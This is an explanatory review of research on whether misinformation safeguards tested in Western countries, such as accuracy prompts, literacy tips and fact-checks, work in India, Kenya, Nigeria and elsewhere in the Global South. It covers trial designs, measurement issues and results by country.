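# Do misinformation safeguards tested in Western countries work in the Global South?

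## What the safeguards are and what differs between countries

Misinformation is a claim about the world that is false or that contradicts good evidence and expert opinion. Safeguards are measures to reduce belief in such claims or slow their spread. Social media companies, schools, newsrooms, fact-checking organisations and, more recently, AI developers have built them, and researchers have tested many in randomised trials, mostly on people in the United States and Europe. Most of the world's population lives in the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, loosely called the Global South. *Researching and Countering Misinformation in the Global South*, by Badrinathan and Chauchard, links WhatsApp rumours in India to lynchings of people from minorities, and falsehoods on Facebook to ethnic violence in Ethiopia.

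### The safeguards

An accuracy prompt is a short cue, such as a question about whether a headline is true, that makes people think about accuracy before they decide what to share. The first tests used American survey-takers and Twitter users. Fact-checking, also called debunking, means publishing a verdict on a specific claim after it has circulated. Specialist fact-checking outlets emerged in the United States in the 2000s, and most participants in the early experiments on corrections were American.

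Prebunking, or inoculation, aims to prepare people for misinformation before they see it. It warns them that someone is about to try to mislead them, shows them a weakened version of the misleading argument, and gives them counter-arguments. *Interventions to Counter Misinformation* (Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the American psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in the 1960s. Some versions address a single false claim, while others teach people about a technique, such as the use of fake experts, in the hope that they will recognise it elsewhere.

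Media literacy training teaches general skills for judging information. In the Global North it is usually a brief text with a few tips, while trials in the Global South have used videos, as well as courses that last days or weeks.

A credibility label marks a post or a source as doubtful. Facebook tried out "disputed" tags in the United States after the 2016 election. An AI label marks content as made or altered with AI, and the early experiments on these labels recruited mostly Americans online. Crowd-written notes are corrections that volunteers attach to posts. The platform displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter piloted its version, now called Community Notes, in the United States in 2021.

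AI detectors estimate whether a machine produced an image, a recording or a text. European and American laboratories assembled the first large test sets for them. Provenance data records how a file was made, using metadata or a watermark. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and several partners wrote the main technical standard. Fact-checking chatbots answer questions about a claim or argue with the person who believes it. They became prominent through 2024 experiments in which Americans debated conspiracy theories with a language model. Limits on forwarding messages are an exception to this Western focus, since WhatsApp imposed its strictest early limit in India, in 2018.

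### How researchers measure success

Most trials ask participants to rate claims. Belief is how accurate a person rates a claim, and sharing intention is how likely they say they would be to pass it on. Both are survey answers, so people can say they would not share a claim without having to act on it. Few trials observe what people go on to send.

Discernment is the average rating people give to true items minus the average they give to false ones. It helps separate better judgment from a general loss of trust, either of which can lower belief in false claims. Suppose people rate claims from 1 to 4 and, before any training, give true headlines 2.8 and false ones 2.0, so discernment is 0.8. If a course lowers the false rating to 1.8 and leaves the true rating unchanged, discernment rises to 1.0. If another course lowers the false rating to 1.8 but also lowers the true rating to 2.5, discernment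 falls to 0.7. The second course has done harm, but a researcher who measured only belief in false headlines would rate the two equally. Badrinathan and Chauchard describe a real example, a trial of weekly information digests in which people's ability to identify misinformation rose by eleven percentage points while their belief in true news fell.

Badrinathan and Chauchard also question the measure itself. Some versions reward trust in reputable outlets, and it may be unclear which outlets are reputable in a country where the government or a few families own the main ones.

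Studies use different scales, so reviewers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, which measures how widely people's answers spread. If the ratings in the example have an SD of 0.8, a fall of 0.2 points is an effect of 0.25 SD, which some papers write as d = 0.25. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 24, a fall of six points is also 0.25 SD. Dividing by the SD can distort comparisons between countries, because the SD is smaller among people who resemble each other and so give similar answers. If the SD is only 0.5, the same fall of 0.2 points becomes 0.4 SD. A panel of educated city-dwellers could therefore show a larger effect than a mixed rural sample even if both groups' ratings fell by the same amount.

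Lastly, many people invited to a programme never attend. The intent-to-treat estimate is the average effect on everyone assigned to the programme, including those who don't attend. If researchers invite 1,000 people, 400 attend, and the programme improves discernment by 0.5 SD among those 400 and has no effect on the rest, the intent-to-treat estimate is 0.2 SD. A ministry deciding whether to pay for the programme should use the 0.2 SD estimate, because some of the people it invites won't attend either.

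### Where the trials took place

Blair and colleagues wrote their review for USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency. They collected 155 randomised studies, which between them tested 176 interventions, and found that more than 80% of the studies ran in one or more countries of the Global North. The imbalance varies a great deal between safeguards:

| Safeguard | Studies | Global North | Global South |
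|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks (debunking) | 56 | 49 | 9 |
| Prebunking (inoculation) | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Credibility labels | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| Media literacy training | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Social norm messages | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Accuracy prompts | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Platform alterations | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Contextual labels | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Politician messaging | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Friction | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Journalist training | 3 | 3 | 0 |

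(A study that ran in both regions counts in both columns. Social norm messages tell people that their peers disapprove of spreading falsehoods, friction is an extra step or pause before sharing, and contextual labels give background on where a claim or an image comes from.)

Credibility labels have one Southern study and 23 Northern ones, while media literacy training has nearly equal numbers from each. The real gap is probably wider than the table shows, because for the most heavily studied safeguards Blair and colleagues searched only recent Northern work and left the older trials to earlier reviews. Their search of Northern work started at 2017 for fact-checks, 2020 for credibility labels and 2021 for prebunking. Their collection stops in 2023, and none of its eleven categories covers crowd-written notes, AI detectors or chatbots.

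The pattern arose partly because researchers studied the misinformation they encountered themselves, on the platforms they used. *Countering Misinformation*, another review that finds most research concentrated in Europe and North America, reports that academic publications on misinformation rose from 231 in 2015 to 1,925 in 2021, and that interest grew sharply only after the 2016 American presidential election.

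Blair and colleagues warn that the Northern and Southern results may not be directly comparable, because the Southern trials are newer on average and more of them are unpublished. Journals prefer positive results, so an unpublished trial is more likely to report no effect. Some of the apparent weakness of safeguards in the South may therefore come from publication bias, and would disappear if unpublished Northern trials were also counted.

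In April 2023, they also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners in misinformation and governance online, asking how USAID should divide 100 units of funding between types of intervention in developing countries. The favourites were media literacy training, journalist training and platform alterations, which together account for only 29 of the studies. Respondents were least enthusiastic about fact-checks, prebunking and the psychological measures, which have the most trials and the best record. Perhaps the experts know that the tested measures have small effects and want something stronger. It is also easy to be hopeful about a measure that has not been tested much. The investigators recruited respondents through their own mailing lists and networks, so the answers indicate what people in the field would like to try but are little evidence of what works.

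Blair and colleagues then asked whether the measures with a good record in the North would work as well in developing countries. Researchers who study the North expected about the same effect. Researchers who study the South and practitioners tended to expect a smaller one, and no group expected a larger one.

### Apps, literacy and trust

The most recent comparable figures on how people get news come from a yearly online survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The 2026 edition covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, but its samples are limited in several Global South countries. The institute's *Country and market data* (2026) describes the samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as representative of younger English-speakers, and the survey included nobody over 50 in Kenya or Nigeria.

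The difference that researchers mention most is the use of messaging apps. The Eastleigh Voice (2026), a Nairobi news outlet, reports that 62% of respondents in Kenya use WhatsApp for news, up from 46% a year earlier and well above the global average of 26%. The News Minute, an Indian site, gives 56% for India. In Brazil, 80% of people get news digitally, largely through WhatsApp and YouTube, according to Ncube, Wasserman and Seward in *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South*. In the mostly Northern group of major markets covered by Press Gazette (2026), Facebook is still the largest social network for news, followed by YouTube at 24%, while X, where much of the early research took place, is at 11%.

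Facebook and X rank posts, so they can push one down, label it or display a note. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so nobody between the sender and the receiver can read them. Badrinathan and Chauchard conclude that labels, changes to the feed and platform-run fact-checks do not suit such apps. Researchers also have trouble finding out how much false content circulates on them. Their findings suggest that a large share of the misinformation there consists of images, which are harder to search for.

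The contrast is easy to overstate, though. Reuters Institute's *India* page puts use of YouTube for news at 58%, slightly ahead of WhatsApp, and YouTube has overtaken Facebook as the leading digital news platform in Kenya. YouTube is a public platform with a ranking algorithm, so labels can work there much as they do in the United States if the company applies them. It may not, since Ncube and colleagues find that the large platforms invest little in moderation in African languages and that by 2025 many were rolling back fact-checking partnerships and other measures.

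Countries also differ in internet access, digital literacy and language. Internet penetration is 35% in Kenya and 41% in Nigeria, according to the news site Khusoko, so an online safeguard misses more than half the population of either country, even if it works. About one in four households in rural India is digitally literate, according to a 2021 estimate cited in *Towards the study of world misinformation* (Ronzani, 2025). The Reuters Institute notes that India also has 780 languages. Women are heavily underrepresented among internet users in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. People who join online survey panels are more likely than their neighbours to own a mobile phone, and they have more schooling and know more about politics.

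Low literacy could make media literacy training either more or less effective. Blair and colleagues point out that it may leave people more exposed to false claims and also leave more room for training to help. One expert in their survey argued that the same amount of teaching should do more for people who know little about misinformation to begin with. But a course may also assume skills its audience lacks. Blair and colleagues find some evidence for this in the Global South, where the successes of media literacy training come from groups that were already well educated.

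The people most vulnerable to misinformation may also differ between countries. North American studies find that older people and conservatives are more likely to fall for false news. Badrinathan and Chauchard report that older and less liberal respondents in a large Indian town were better at judging news. They also report that, across eight national surveys in Indonesia, belief in falsehoods was more common among the young, the educated and the wealthy. A programme in either place that copied its target group from an American study would have aimed at the wrong people.

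Trust in news varies widely within the Global South and is not generally lower than in the North. Across 48 markets, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, the lowest share in ten years, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The share is 25% in the United States, while Kenya and Nigeria tie for the highest at 68%. India is at 39%, Thailand at 47% and Morocco at 28%, and the Philippines ranks last, as PhilSTAR Life reports in *Filipinos' trust in news lowest among 48 nations in 2026* (2026). The young English-speakers in the Kenyan and Nigerian samples may well trust the news more than the rest of their countries do, but the 43-point gap with the United States is probably too large for sampling alone to explain.

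High trust in news need not help a safeguard, because it might lead people to believe either a fact-check or the false report it corrects. Trust in whoever issues the correction is what matters, and in some countries the government's conduct affects that trust. Ncube and colleagues write that officials in Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania have used vaguely worded "fake news" laws to silence journalists and activists. Jordan's 2023 cybercrime law has had a similar effect, and India ranks 157th of 180 countries for press freedom. Citizens who have seen the state call true reporting false have reason to be wary when an official body says a rumour is false. Where the state is also weak, people rely more on relatives and on religious or ethnic leaders for information. Blair and colleagues find that corrections in the Global South work better when they come from a source people trust or see as one of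 their own.

### How far the argument for a misfit goes

Ronzani argues from differences like these that methods from wealthy countries fit badly elsewhere, and that researchers should design new ones with the people concerned, using radio, community meetings and messaging groups. Much of the argument is about sampling, and this part is hard to dispute. Even studies that cover poor countries, such as an experiment that ran in 16 countries on six continents, tend to recruit online, so their participants in Lagos or Manila live rather like those in Boston. If a safeguard works on those people, we learn little about whether it would work on a farmer without a smartphone.

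There is less evidence that the safeguards themselves fail in the Global South. Ronzani contrasts an Indian trial that did not reduce belief in false claims with an American one that did, and describes both as tests of fact-checking. But the Indian participants had an hour of in-person media literacy training, while the Americans read a short list of tips. Because both the country and the treatment differed, the comparison cannot show which explains the difference in results. Blair and colleagues decline to compare media literacy training across regions for this reason. They think there are enough trials to compare fact-checks and prebunking, and judge that both generally work in both regions.

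Results can also fail to replicate within the North. Blair and colleagues mention a prebunking experiment on climate change that did not replicate with German adults. Countries in the South also differ from each other as much as from countries elsewhere, as the trust figures show. One expert whom Blair and colleagues surveyed thought the developing/developed divide might not even be relevant, and expected countering misinformation in India to have more in common with doing so in France than in China. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Misinformation Intervention Database*, which holds the 155 studies, lets users filter trials by regime type, media freedom, income per head and internet penetration, without dividing countries into North and South. For someone in Nairobi deciding what to fund, a trial in a country with similar phones, schools and politics is more useful than the average result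 for the Global South.

### Five steps from a safeguard to a change in behaviour

A safeguard works only if it reaches people, they understand it, they trust it or whoever is behind it, it changes what they believe, and that change affects what they share. Messaging apps and poor internet access mostly interfere with the first step, reaching people. Low literacy and unfamiliar languages make a safeguard harder to understand, and people are less likely to trust it if it comes from a discredited government or press.

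A fact-check loses people who never see it, don't understand it, or don't trust its source, and these losses multiply. Suppose it reaches 40 of every 100 people, 30 of those 40 understand it, and 15 of those 30 trust the source. If belief in the false claim falls by 0.4 SD among those 15, the average effect over all 100 is 0.06 SD, which an ordinary trial would struggle to distinguish from zero. In an online experiment in another country, where every participant sees and understands the same fact-check and 80 in 100 trust the source, the average effect would be 0.32 SD. The fact-check is equally persuasive to those who understand and trust it in both countries, but someone comparing only the averages might conclude that people in the first country are harder to convince.

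Most published trials resemble the online experiment. Blair and colleagues note that researchers typically measure the effects of fact-checks and prebunking only among people who saw them, so these trials don't test whether the safeguards reach people. Few studies track what people actually share, either. Studies of WhatsApp have found that people go on sharing claims that fact-checkers have already debunked. The remedy depends on whether the fact-check never reached the group, members read it but did not believe it, or they believed it and forwarded the claim anyway because it was funny or came from a relative.

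Some safeguards are designed to work without changing what people believe. An accuracy prompt, for example, contains no information about any particular claim. It relies on people already having a fair idea of what is true but not thinking about it when they share a post. This assumption may hold better in some countries than in others.

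## Accuracy prompts and short literacy tips

Accuracy prompts developed from a puzzling result in survey experiments. Participants could usually tell true headlines from false ones when asked to judge accuracy, but they did much worse when asked which ones they would share. Few seemed to want to spread falsehoods, since a large majority said it was important to share only accurate news.

### The inattention theory

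*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) uses a model of limited attention to explain why people share claims they would call false if asked. Someone deciding whether to share a post may care whether it is true, whether it is funny and whether it makes their side look good. They can keep only some of this in mind at once, and on social media they often overlook accuracy. A reminder to think about accuracy should therefore prevent some of these shares.

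The usual prompt asks people to rate the accuracy of one headline on an unrelated subject before they see anything else. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues tested this in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020) and noted that platforms can use it without having to decide what to censor. This practical advantage may be greater in countries where people distrust whoever would make that decision.

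The theory assumes that people recognise most falsehoods when asked, and on average they do. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) pools studies with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, who rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news that fact-checkers had debunked. Because this is an average, people in some of those countries may still do poorly.

The first results on prompts were uneven. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the 2020 experiment and found no effect until they added more participants. The effect they then found was about half the original size. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 prompt experiments that their own group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, prompts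 lowered people's willingness to share false headlines from about 34 to 31 and left true headlines at about 40. They describe this as a 72% increase in sharing discernment, which is a rise of about 4 points from a starting level of about 5.

Facebook launched the best-known set of short literacy tips in 2017, advising readers to be sceptical of headlines, look closely at the link, check the date and see whether anyone else reports the story. Pennycook and Rand count such tips as a kind of accuracy prompt. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (2024) argues that tips teach people something, because their effects last for weeks, whereas a reminder's would fade. The disagreement matters for the Global South because if tips only remind people to think about accuracy, they will fail wherever prompts fail, but if they teach, they might help people who can't yet recognise a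 falsehood.

### The experiment in 16 countries

Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, tested both measures in a survey of 34,286 social media users between February and April 2021. Ten of the countries were in the Global South: Argentina, Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The other six were Australia, Italy, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

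Trials in several countries usually need different claims for each one, which makes the results hard to compare. COVID-19 offered a way round this, because people nearly everywhere were hearing about the same disease and many of the same rumours. Arechar and colleagues collected 30 false and 15 true headlines about it, from sources such as the World Health Organization's list of myths, and ran the survey in nine languages. Each participant saw ten true and ten false headlines and answered on a six-point scale, in one of four groups chosen at random:

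- The Accuracy group judged how accurate each headline was.
- The Sharing group said how likely they would be to share each headline. This was the control group for the prompt and the tips.
- The Prompt group rated the accuracy of one headline that had nothing to do with COVID-19, then answered the same sharing questions.
- The Tips group read four of Facebook's tips, then answered the sharing questions.

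In all 16 countries, people distinguished true from false headlines less well when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy, as the theory predicts. Belief in the true headlines varied little between countries, but Indians believed the false ones more than twice as much as Britons did. Countries' ranking on telling true from false only loosely followed the divide between North and South. Brazil came second and South Africa fourth, both ahead of the United States, while Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia and India came last.

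The prompt raised sharing discernment by 0.171 (95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.244), mainly because people became less willing to share false headlines. That is a rise of about 17% relative to the Sharing group's discernment, the scale Arechar and colleagues use to chart each country's result. The tips raised discernment by 0.076 (0.041 to 0.110), less than half as much.

The prompt's effect varied a lot between countries. Arechar and colleagues report I², the estimated share of this variation that reflects real differences rather than chance, as 74% for the prompt and 0% for the tips. The tips may still work better in some countries than in others, because I² is imprecise with only 16 countries. Its confidence interval reaches 44% for the tips and starts at 32% for the prompt.

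In every country, participants rated the tips as more helpful than the prompt, although the prompt improved discernment by about twice as much. The experts who advised USAID on how to divide its money liked media literacy training best, and they could be making a similar mistake.

### Why the prompt was weaker in some countries

The prompt worked better in countries that were richer, less corrupt and more politically open. Arechar and colleagues trace this to the gap between how well people judge accuracy and how well they choose what to share. The prompt tended to have a larger effect in countries where the gap was wider, with a correlation of 0.76. A country's gap can be narrow because people already share carefully, which leaves a prompt little to improve, or because they don't recognise falsehoods even when asked to judge them, in which case a prompt can't help.

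Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose people in two countries each see 100 false headlines. In both countries, they share 30% of the falsehoods they would recognise if they stopped to think, and 50% of those they believe. In both countries, the prompt halves sharing of the recognisable falsehoods and has no effect on sharing of the believed ones.

| Invented figures, per 100 false headlines | Country A | Country B |
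|---|---|---|
| People would recognise as false if asked | 80 | 40 |
| People believe | 20 | 60 |
| Careless shares, no prompt | 24 | 12 |
| Shares of believed claims | 10 | 30 |
| All shares, no prompt | 34 | 42 |
| All shares, with the prompt | 22 | 36 |

The prompt prevents 12 shares in country A and only 6 in country B, where the problem was bigger. If people in country B recognised none of the falsehoods, the prompt would prevent no shares there. They would need to be told which claims are false or how to find out.

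The correlation of 0.76 may overstate how well the gap explains the results. Arechar and colleagues calculate the prompt's effect in each country as the Prompt group's discernment minus the Sharing group's, and the gap as the Accuracy group's discernment minus the Sharing group's. If a country's Sharing group happened to include unusually careless people, the effect and the gap would both be too large, which alone would produce some correlation. With roughly 500 people in each group, this distortion is probably modest, but the effects are also small.

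A comparison across headlines avoids this flaw and supports the same explanation. The prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines that the Accuracy group found least believable, with a correlation of 0.91. We would expect this if a prompt only stops people from sharing things they can already see are false.

### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

Online surveys miss people who are mostly offline, so Guess and colleagues (2020) also interviewed some in person for *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. They tested the tips on 4,907 Americans shortly after the 2018 midterm elections and on two groups of Hindi speakers during India's 2019 election. One group was an online panel of 3,273 people. The other was a random sample of 3,744 voters from four constituencies in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, where interviewers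 read everything aloud because many people could not read well. The Americans received ten tips and the Indians six, adapted from tips that Facebook and WhatsApp had published in India. Participants then rated headlines on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate", so the main results concern belief, not sharing.

| | United States, online | India, online | India, face to face |
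|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 32% | 76% | 6% |
| Rated false headlines accurate, without tips | 32% | 49% | 62% |
| Rated false headlines accurate, with tips | 24% | 44% | no detectable change |
| Gain in discernment (four-point scale) | 0.146 | 0.063 | none detectable |

Discernment improved in relative terms by 26.5% among American participants and by about 17% among online Indian participants. About three weeks later, roughly a third of the American gain remained. Guess and colleagues found no lasting effect in India, although fewer than half of the online panel returned for the second survey.

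The weaker result among online Indians seems to be largely because fewer of them understood the tips. When Guess and colleagues asked people questions about the tips, 66% of the Americans passed, against only 28% of the online Indians. Among people who understood the tips, the estimated gain in discernment was 0.223 in the United States and 0.221 in India. This estimate assumes that the tips did nothing for anyone who failed the questions, which is unlikely to be exactly right. If it is roughly right, the tips helped Indians who understood them about as much as they helped Americans who did, and clearer wording might close much of the gap.

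Indians also appear to have used the tips differently. Americans became most sceptical of the headlines that looked least plausible to begin with, but online Indians showed no such pattern. Their belief in mainstream news fell by more than half as much as their belief in false news, compared with less than a quarter as much in the United States. So the Indians may have learned partly to doubt all news. In America too, the 2024 trial of health tips made people more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate news about cancer.

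In the villages, the tips had no detectable effect on belief in false headlines or on discernment. The villagers differed from the online panel in many ways, so the cause is hard to identify. Only 11% of the villagers used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online panel, so most had little practice at judging the kind of message the tips describe. Much of Facebook's original list is also about links, layout and photographs, which are missing when an interviewer reads a headline aloud. Among the villagers who used WhatsApp, the effect looked similar to the one online, but there were too few of them to be sure.

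The evidence for this contrast is mixed. When Guess and colleagues compared the two Indian groups directly, the effect on belief in false headlines differed significantly, but the effect on discernment did not. The villagers showed no measurable gain, but the data are also consistent with a gain as small as the one online, which would be easy to miss.

### Prompts and tips side by side in Kenya and Nigeria

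Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, compared accuracy prompts with literacy tips on a platform their participants already used. Starting in February 2021, they advertised on Facebook and gave about $0.50 of mobile airtime to people who completed a survey with a chatbot in Messenger. They first tested 40 combinations of measures on 4,761 people, using an algorithm that assigned later arrivals more often to the combinations that had worked for similar people. From this stage they chose four measures to test on a new sample of 10,531 people. These were the accuracy prompt, Facebook's ten tips, and two kinds of notice attached to false posts (a fact-checker's warning and a related article from a verified source).

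Participants saw four posts before the treatment and four after it, half of them true. For each post, they said whether they would share it publicly on their Timeline and whether they would send it privately through Messenger. The control group wanted to share 46.6% of the false posts in at least one of these ways. The prompt reduced this by 2.3 percentage points (confidence interval 0.35 to 4.2), a relative fall of 4.9%, and had no detectable effect on true posts. The tips reduced it by 2.0 points, with an interval that just includes zero. The 0.3-point difference between the prompt and the tips is far too small to rank them. Neither kind of notice on flagged posts had a detectable effect. Some people may have wanted to share a flagged post to pass on the warning.

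The 2.3-point fall among Kenyans and Nigerians compares reasonably well with Northern results. In the experiments that Pennycook and Rand pooled, the same type of prompt, in which people rate a single headline, lowered willingness to share false headlines by 2.7 points. The relative fall there was larger, at 8.2%, because those participants were already less willing to share false headlines. The scales differed, as the Kenyans and Nigerians gave yes-or-no answers, but the results do not suggest that the prompt failed to transfer.

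Offer-Westort and colleagues use their own version of discernment, half the number of true shares minus the number of false shares, so a false share counts twice as much as a true one. Someone who would share every post by both routes scores −2, and someone who would share nothing scores 0. This weighting makes sense if a false cure does more harm than a true post does good, but it also favors interventions that make people share less of everything. With equal weights, discernment rises from about 19.8 to 22.6 points in their estimates, or 14%, which is close to the average in the 16-country experiment.

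The study's most useful finding is that different people respond better to different measures. It used first-stage data to predict which measure would suit each person in the second stage. This was the prompt for 79% of people, who tended to be younger and more digitally literate, and the tips for the other 21%. This smaller group wanted to share 55.5% of false posts after the prompt and 49.0% after the tips, a much bigger difference than any average effect in the study. Giving each person the measure predicted to suit them would have cut false sharing by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the prompt alone. The analysis was not registered in advance, so it needs repeating. It fits the inattention theory in that people who have the skills benefit from a reminder to use them, while people who lack them do better with instruction. It also suggests that tips do more than remind.

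The prompt reduced false sharing by 2.5 points publicly on Timeline and by 1.8 points privately through Messenger, where the interval again just includes zero. People in the control group were slightly more willing to send a false post privately (41.9%) than to publish it (38.7%). Offer-Westort and colleagues suggest that a prompt may remind people that their friends value accuracy, which would make them careful mostly in public. If so, prompts will be weaker in the private channels that many people in the Global South use. But an app can show a general reminder without reading messages, so encryption does not prevent WhatsApp from trying one.

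### How far the results carry

Arechar and colleagues conclude that measures developed in the United States generalise broadly and that countries can use similar solutions against misinformation. Their data show that prompts and tips can work outside the West, but the evidence covers only a particular kind of person.

Arechar and colleagues recruited participants from an online survey marketplace and matched them to each country's age and sex distribution, but in some countries the participants had much more schooling than the population. Of the 54,757 people who started, 20,216 had to stop because they had no social media account or failed a simple attention check. Pennycook and Rand found that prompts work better on attentive people, so screening out the inattentive probably makes the prompt look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. Arechar and colleagues respond to the concern about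 schooling by noting that education made no difference to the effects within their samples. This suggests the effects may be similar for people with slightly less education than the average participant, but the results from the villages in Uttar Pradesh are a reason not to extend that conclusion much further.

The Kenyan and Nigerian participants were not typical of their countries either, although they were recruited through Facebook rather than a survey company. Offer-Westort and colleagues compared them with respondents to Afrobarometer, a nationally representative survey. The average Kenyan participant was 29 and had a qualification beyond secondary school, while the average Kenyan in Afrobarometer was 36 and had not finished secondary school. The Nigerian participants were younger, better educated and more urban than Nigerians overall.

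The 16-country experiment was also limited to headlines making clear-cut claims about COVID-19. We don't know whether the results would hold for a doctored photograph, a voice note from a cousin or a rumour about a local election, and prompts work least well on claims that people already find believable. Half of the headlines were false, a far higher share than most people see in real life. This may matter less than it seems, since *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024) reports that a stronger prompt, which also told people that most Americans disapprove of sharing falsehoods, worked when false posts were rare.

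All of the sharing was hypothetical. Arechar and colleagues reasonably argue that participants were not simply trying to please them, because the tips openly tell people to be careful and yet had less effect than the subtler prompt. They also cite a field experiment in which prompts improved what Twitter users actually shared, but most of those users were American. No one in the 16 countries saw the prompt more than once, and Pennycook and Rand list among the open questions whether the effect lasts and whether people get used to the prompts. People might soon start dismissing a reminder that WhatsApp showed every day.

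FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists two replications of the 2020 prompt experiment in its replication atlas and rates both as mixed. One is the American study by Roozenbeek and colleagues. The other, from 2022, found no significant effect among 1,049 people in Kyrgyzstan and mixed results in India. The Kyrgyz result is weak evidence against prompts. With about 525 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.12 SD either way, so a trial of that size would usually miss an effect of 0.1 SD, which is about the size prompt effects often are.

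In 2025, Le Foll, Leung and colleagues reanalyzed the 16-country data in *A Comment on Arechar et al.'s (2023) "Understanding and Combatting Misinformation"*. They rewrote the analysis in a different programming language and obtained figures and numbers that closely resembled the published ones, including those for the prompt and the tips, so a calculation error is an unlikely explanation for the results. They also found that the original code lacked the parts needed to draw most of the figures, and that differences between the plan and the article made it hard to judge how closely the researchers had followed their plan. Because the reanalysis used the same 34,286 people, it can't show whether a new sample in Egypt or the Philippines would respond in the same way.

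## Fact-checks and how they reach people

Fact-checks might help people who already believe a false claim, whom accuracy prompts miss. But in most trials, researchers show the fact-check to every participant, so they can't tell whether people would read it on their own. To find out, they have to send fact-checks to people's phones over weeks or months, and few have done so.

### What a fact-check does to a reader

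The fact-checking organisations Full Fact in Britain, Africa Check in South Africa and Chequeado in Argentina worked with two American academics, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, to set up the best-known test of fact-checks outside the North (Full Fact, *Fact checking works*, 2021). Porter and Wood ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom (*The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, 2021). They tested 22 fact-checks on subjects such as COVID-19, climate change and the economy, two of them in all four countries. Some participants saw a false claim, some saw the claim followed by the fact-check, and a control group saw neither.

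The fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Seeing a false claim without a fact-check raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points. The results differed surprisingly little between countries. Most of the effects were still detectable about two weeks later, in a second survey of the same people.

The fact-checkers had a stake in this result. They decided beforehand to write up the findings whatever the outcome, which removes one source of bias, but the selection may still have favoured clear, persuasive fact-checks. A later, larger study, Porter, Velez and Wood's *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (2023), found a much smaller effect in the same direction. It surveyed 10,600 people in the summer of 2021. Seven of the countries were in the Global South: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa.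 Each participant went through three rounds, each about a different false claim, and was randomly assigned to see the claim, the claim with a fact-check, or only the questions. Two claims were the same everywhere (that the Gates Foundation profits from vaccines, and that mRNA vaccines alter people's DNA), and the third was a local rumour.

The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by 0.16 points on a four-point scale. This is about 5% of the possible range, compared with about 15% in the four-country study. The topic may explain much of the difference, because by mid-2021 many people had already made up their minds about vaccines. Porter and colleagues found that the third of participants most sceptical of vaccines changed their beliefs least.

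The vaccine study is also less encouraging about how long the effect lasts. Two weeks later, an estimated 39% of the improvement remained, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The follow-up left out Nigeria, Peru and South Africa, so the evidence of lasting effects in Africa comes from the four-country study.

The fact-checks also did not make people detectably more willing to get vaccinated. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the study could reliably detect only changes of 0.27 SD or more in vaccination intentions, and a correction that shifts beliefs by 0.16 points is unlikely to shift intentions that much. The study could detect a much smaller change, 0.055 SD, in general attitudes towards vaccines, and it found none. So a fact-check can persuade someone that a particular rumour is false without changing their opinion of vaccines.

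Both studies tested existing fact-checks, in countries that have fact-checking organisations, on claims those organisations had chosen to investigate. Participants in the vaccine study could not skip the videos, whereas at home they could have.

### Whether it matters who makes the correction

The vaccine study gives some reason to doubt that people who distrust the press or the state will reject corrections from either. Its two common fact-checks were translated from PolitiFact, an American outlet, and the one about mRNA vaccines had an effect statistically indistinguishable from that of the local fact-checks.

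Experiments that vary the source of a correction have mixed results. Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*. When reviewers compare separate studies, corrections from experts look more effective. But when a single experiment changes only the name attached to a correction, the name tends to matter less than the content. In one such test, corrections from the World Health Organization worked about as well as those from anonymous Facebook users. In their own experiment in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, corrections worked equally well on people who trusted the news and people who did not.

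The wording of a correction can matter, especially when it appeals to the reader's own community. Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025), in *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*, recruited 1,600 Hindu adults from an Indian online panel. More than half believed each false headline about COVID-19, and on average they classified 6 out of 12 headlines correctly, no better than chance.

Each participant saw a screenshot of a WhatsApp chat. The control group read a conversation about something neutral, such as sports or wildlife. In the other four groups one user posted a falsehood and another corrected it, in one of these ways:

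- A plain correction said that the claim was wrong.
- A religious correction added verses from Hindu scripture about truthfulness and not slandering others.
- Two further versions used the religious message and also showed the name of the group chat, which identified it as either a Hindu group or a group of supporters of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The person making the correction also urged members to verify doubtful claims before posting them.

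All four corrections reduced belief in conspiracy theories, such as the idea that the virus was a Chinese weapon. The religious message reduced vulnerability to these theories by about 16% compared with the control group, and was the only version that clearly worked better than the plain correction. Readers of the religious versions, but not of the plain correction, also became better at spotting conspiracy theories that had not come up in the chat.

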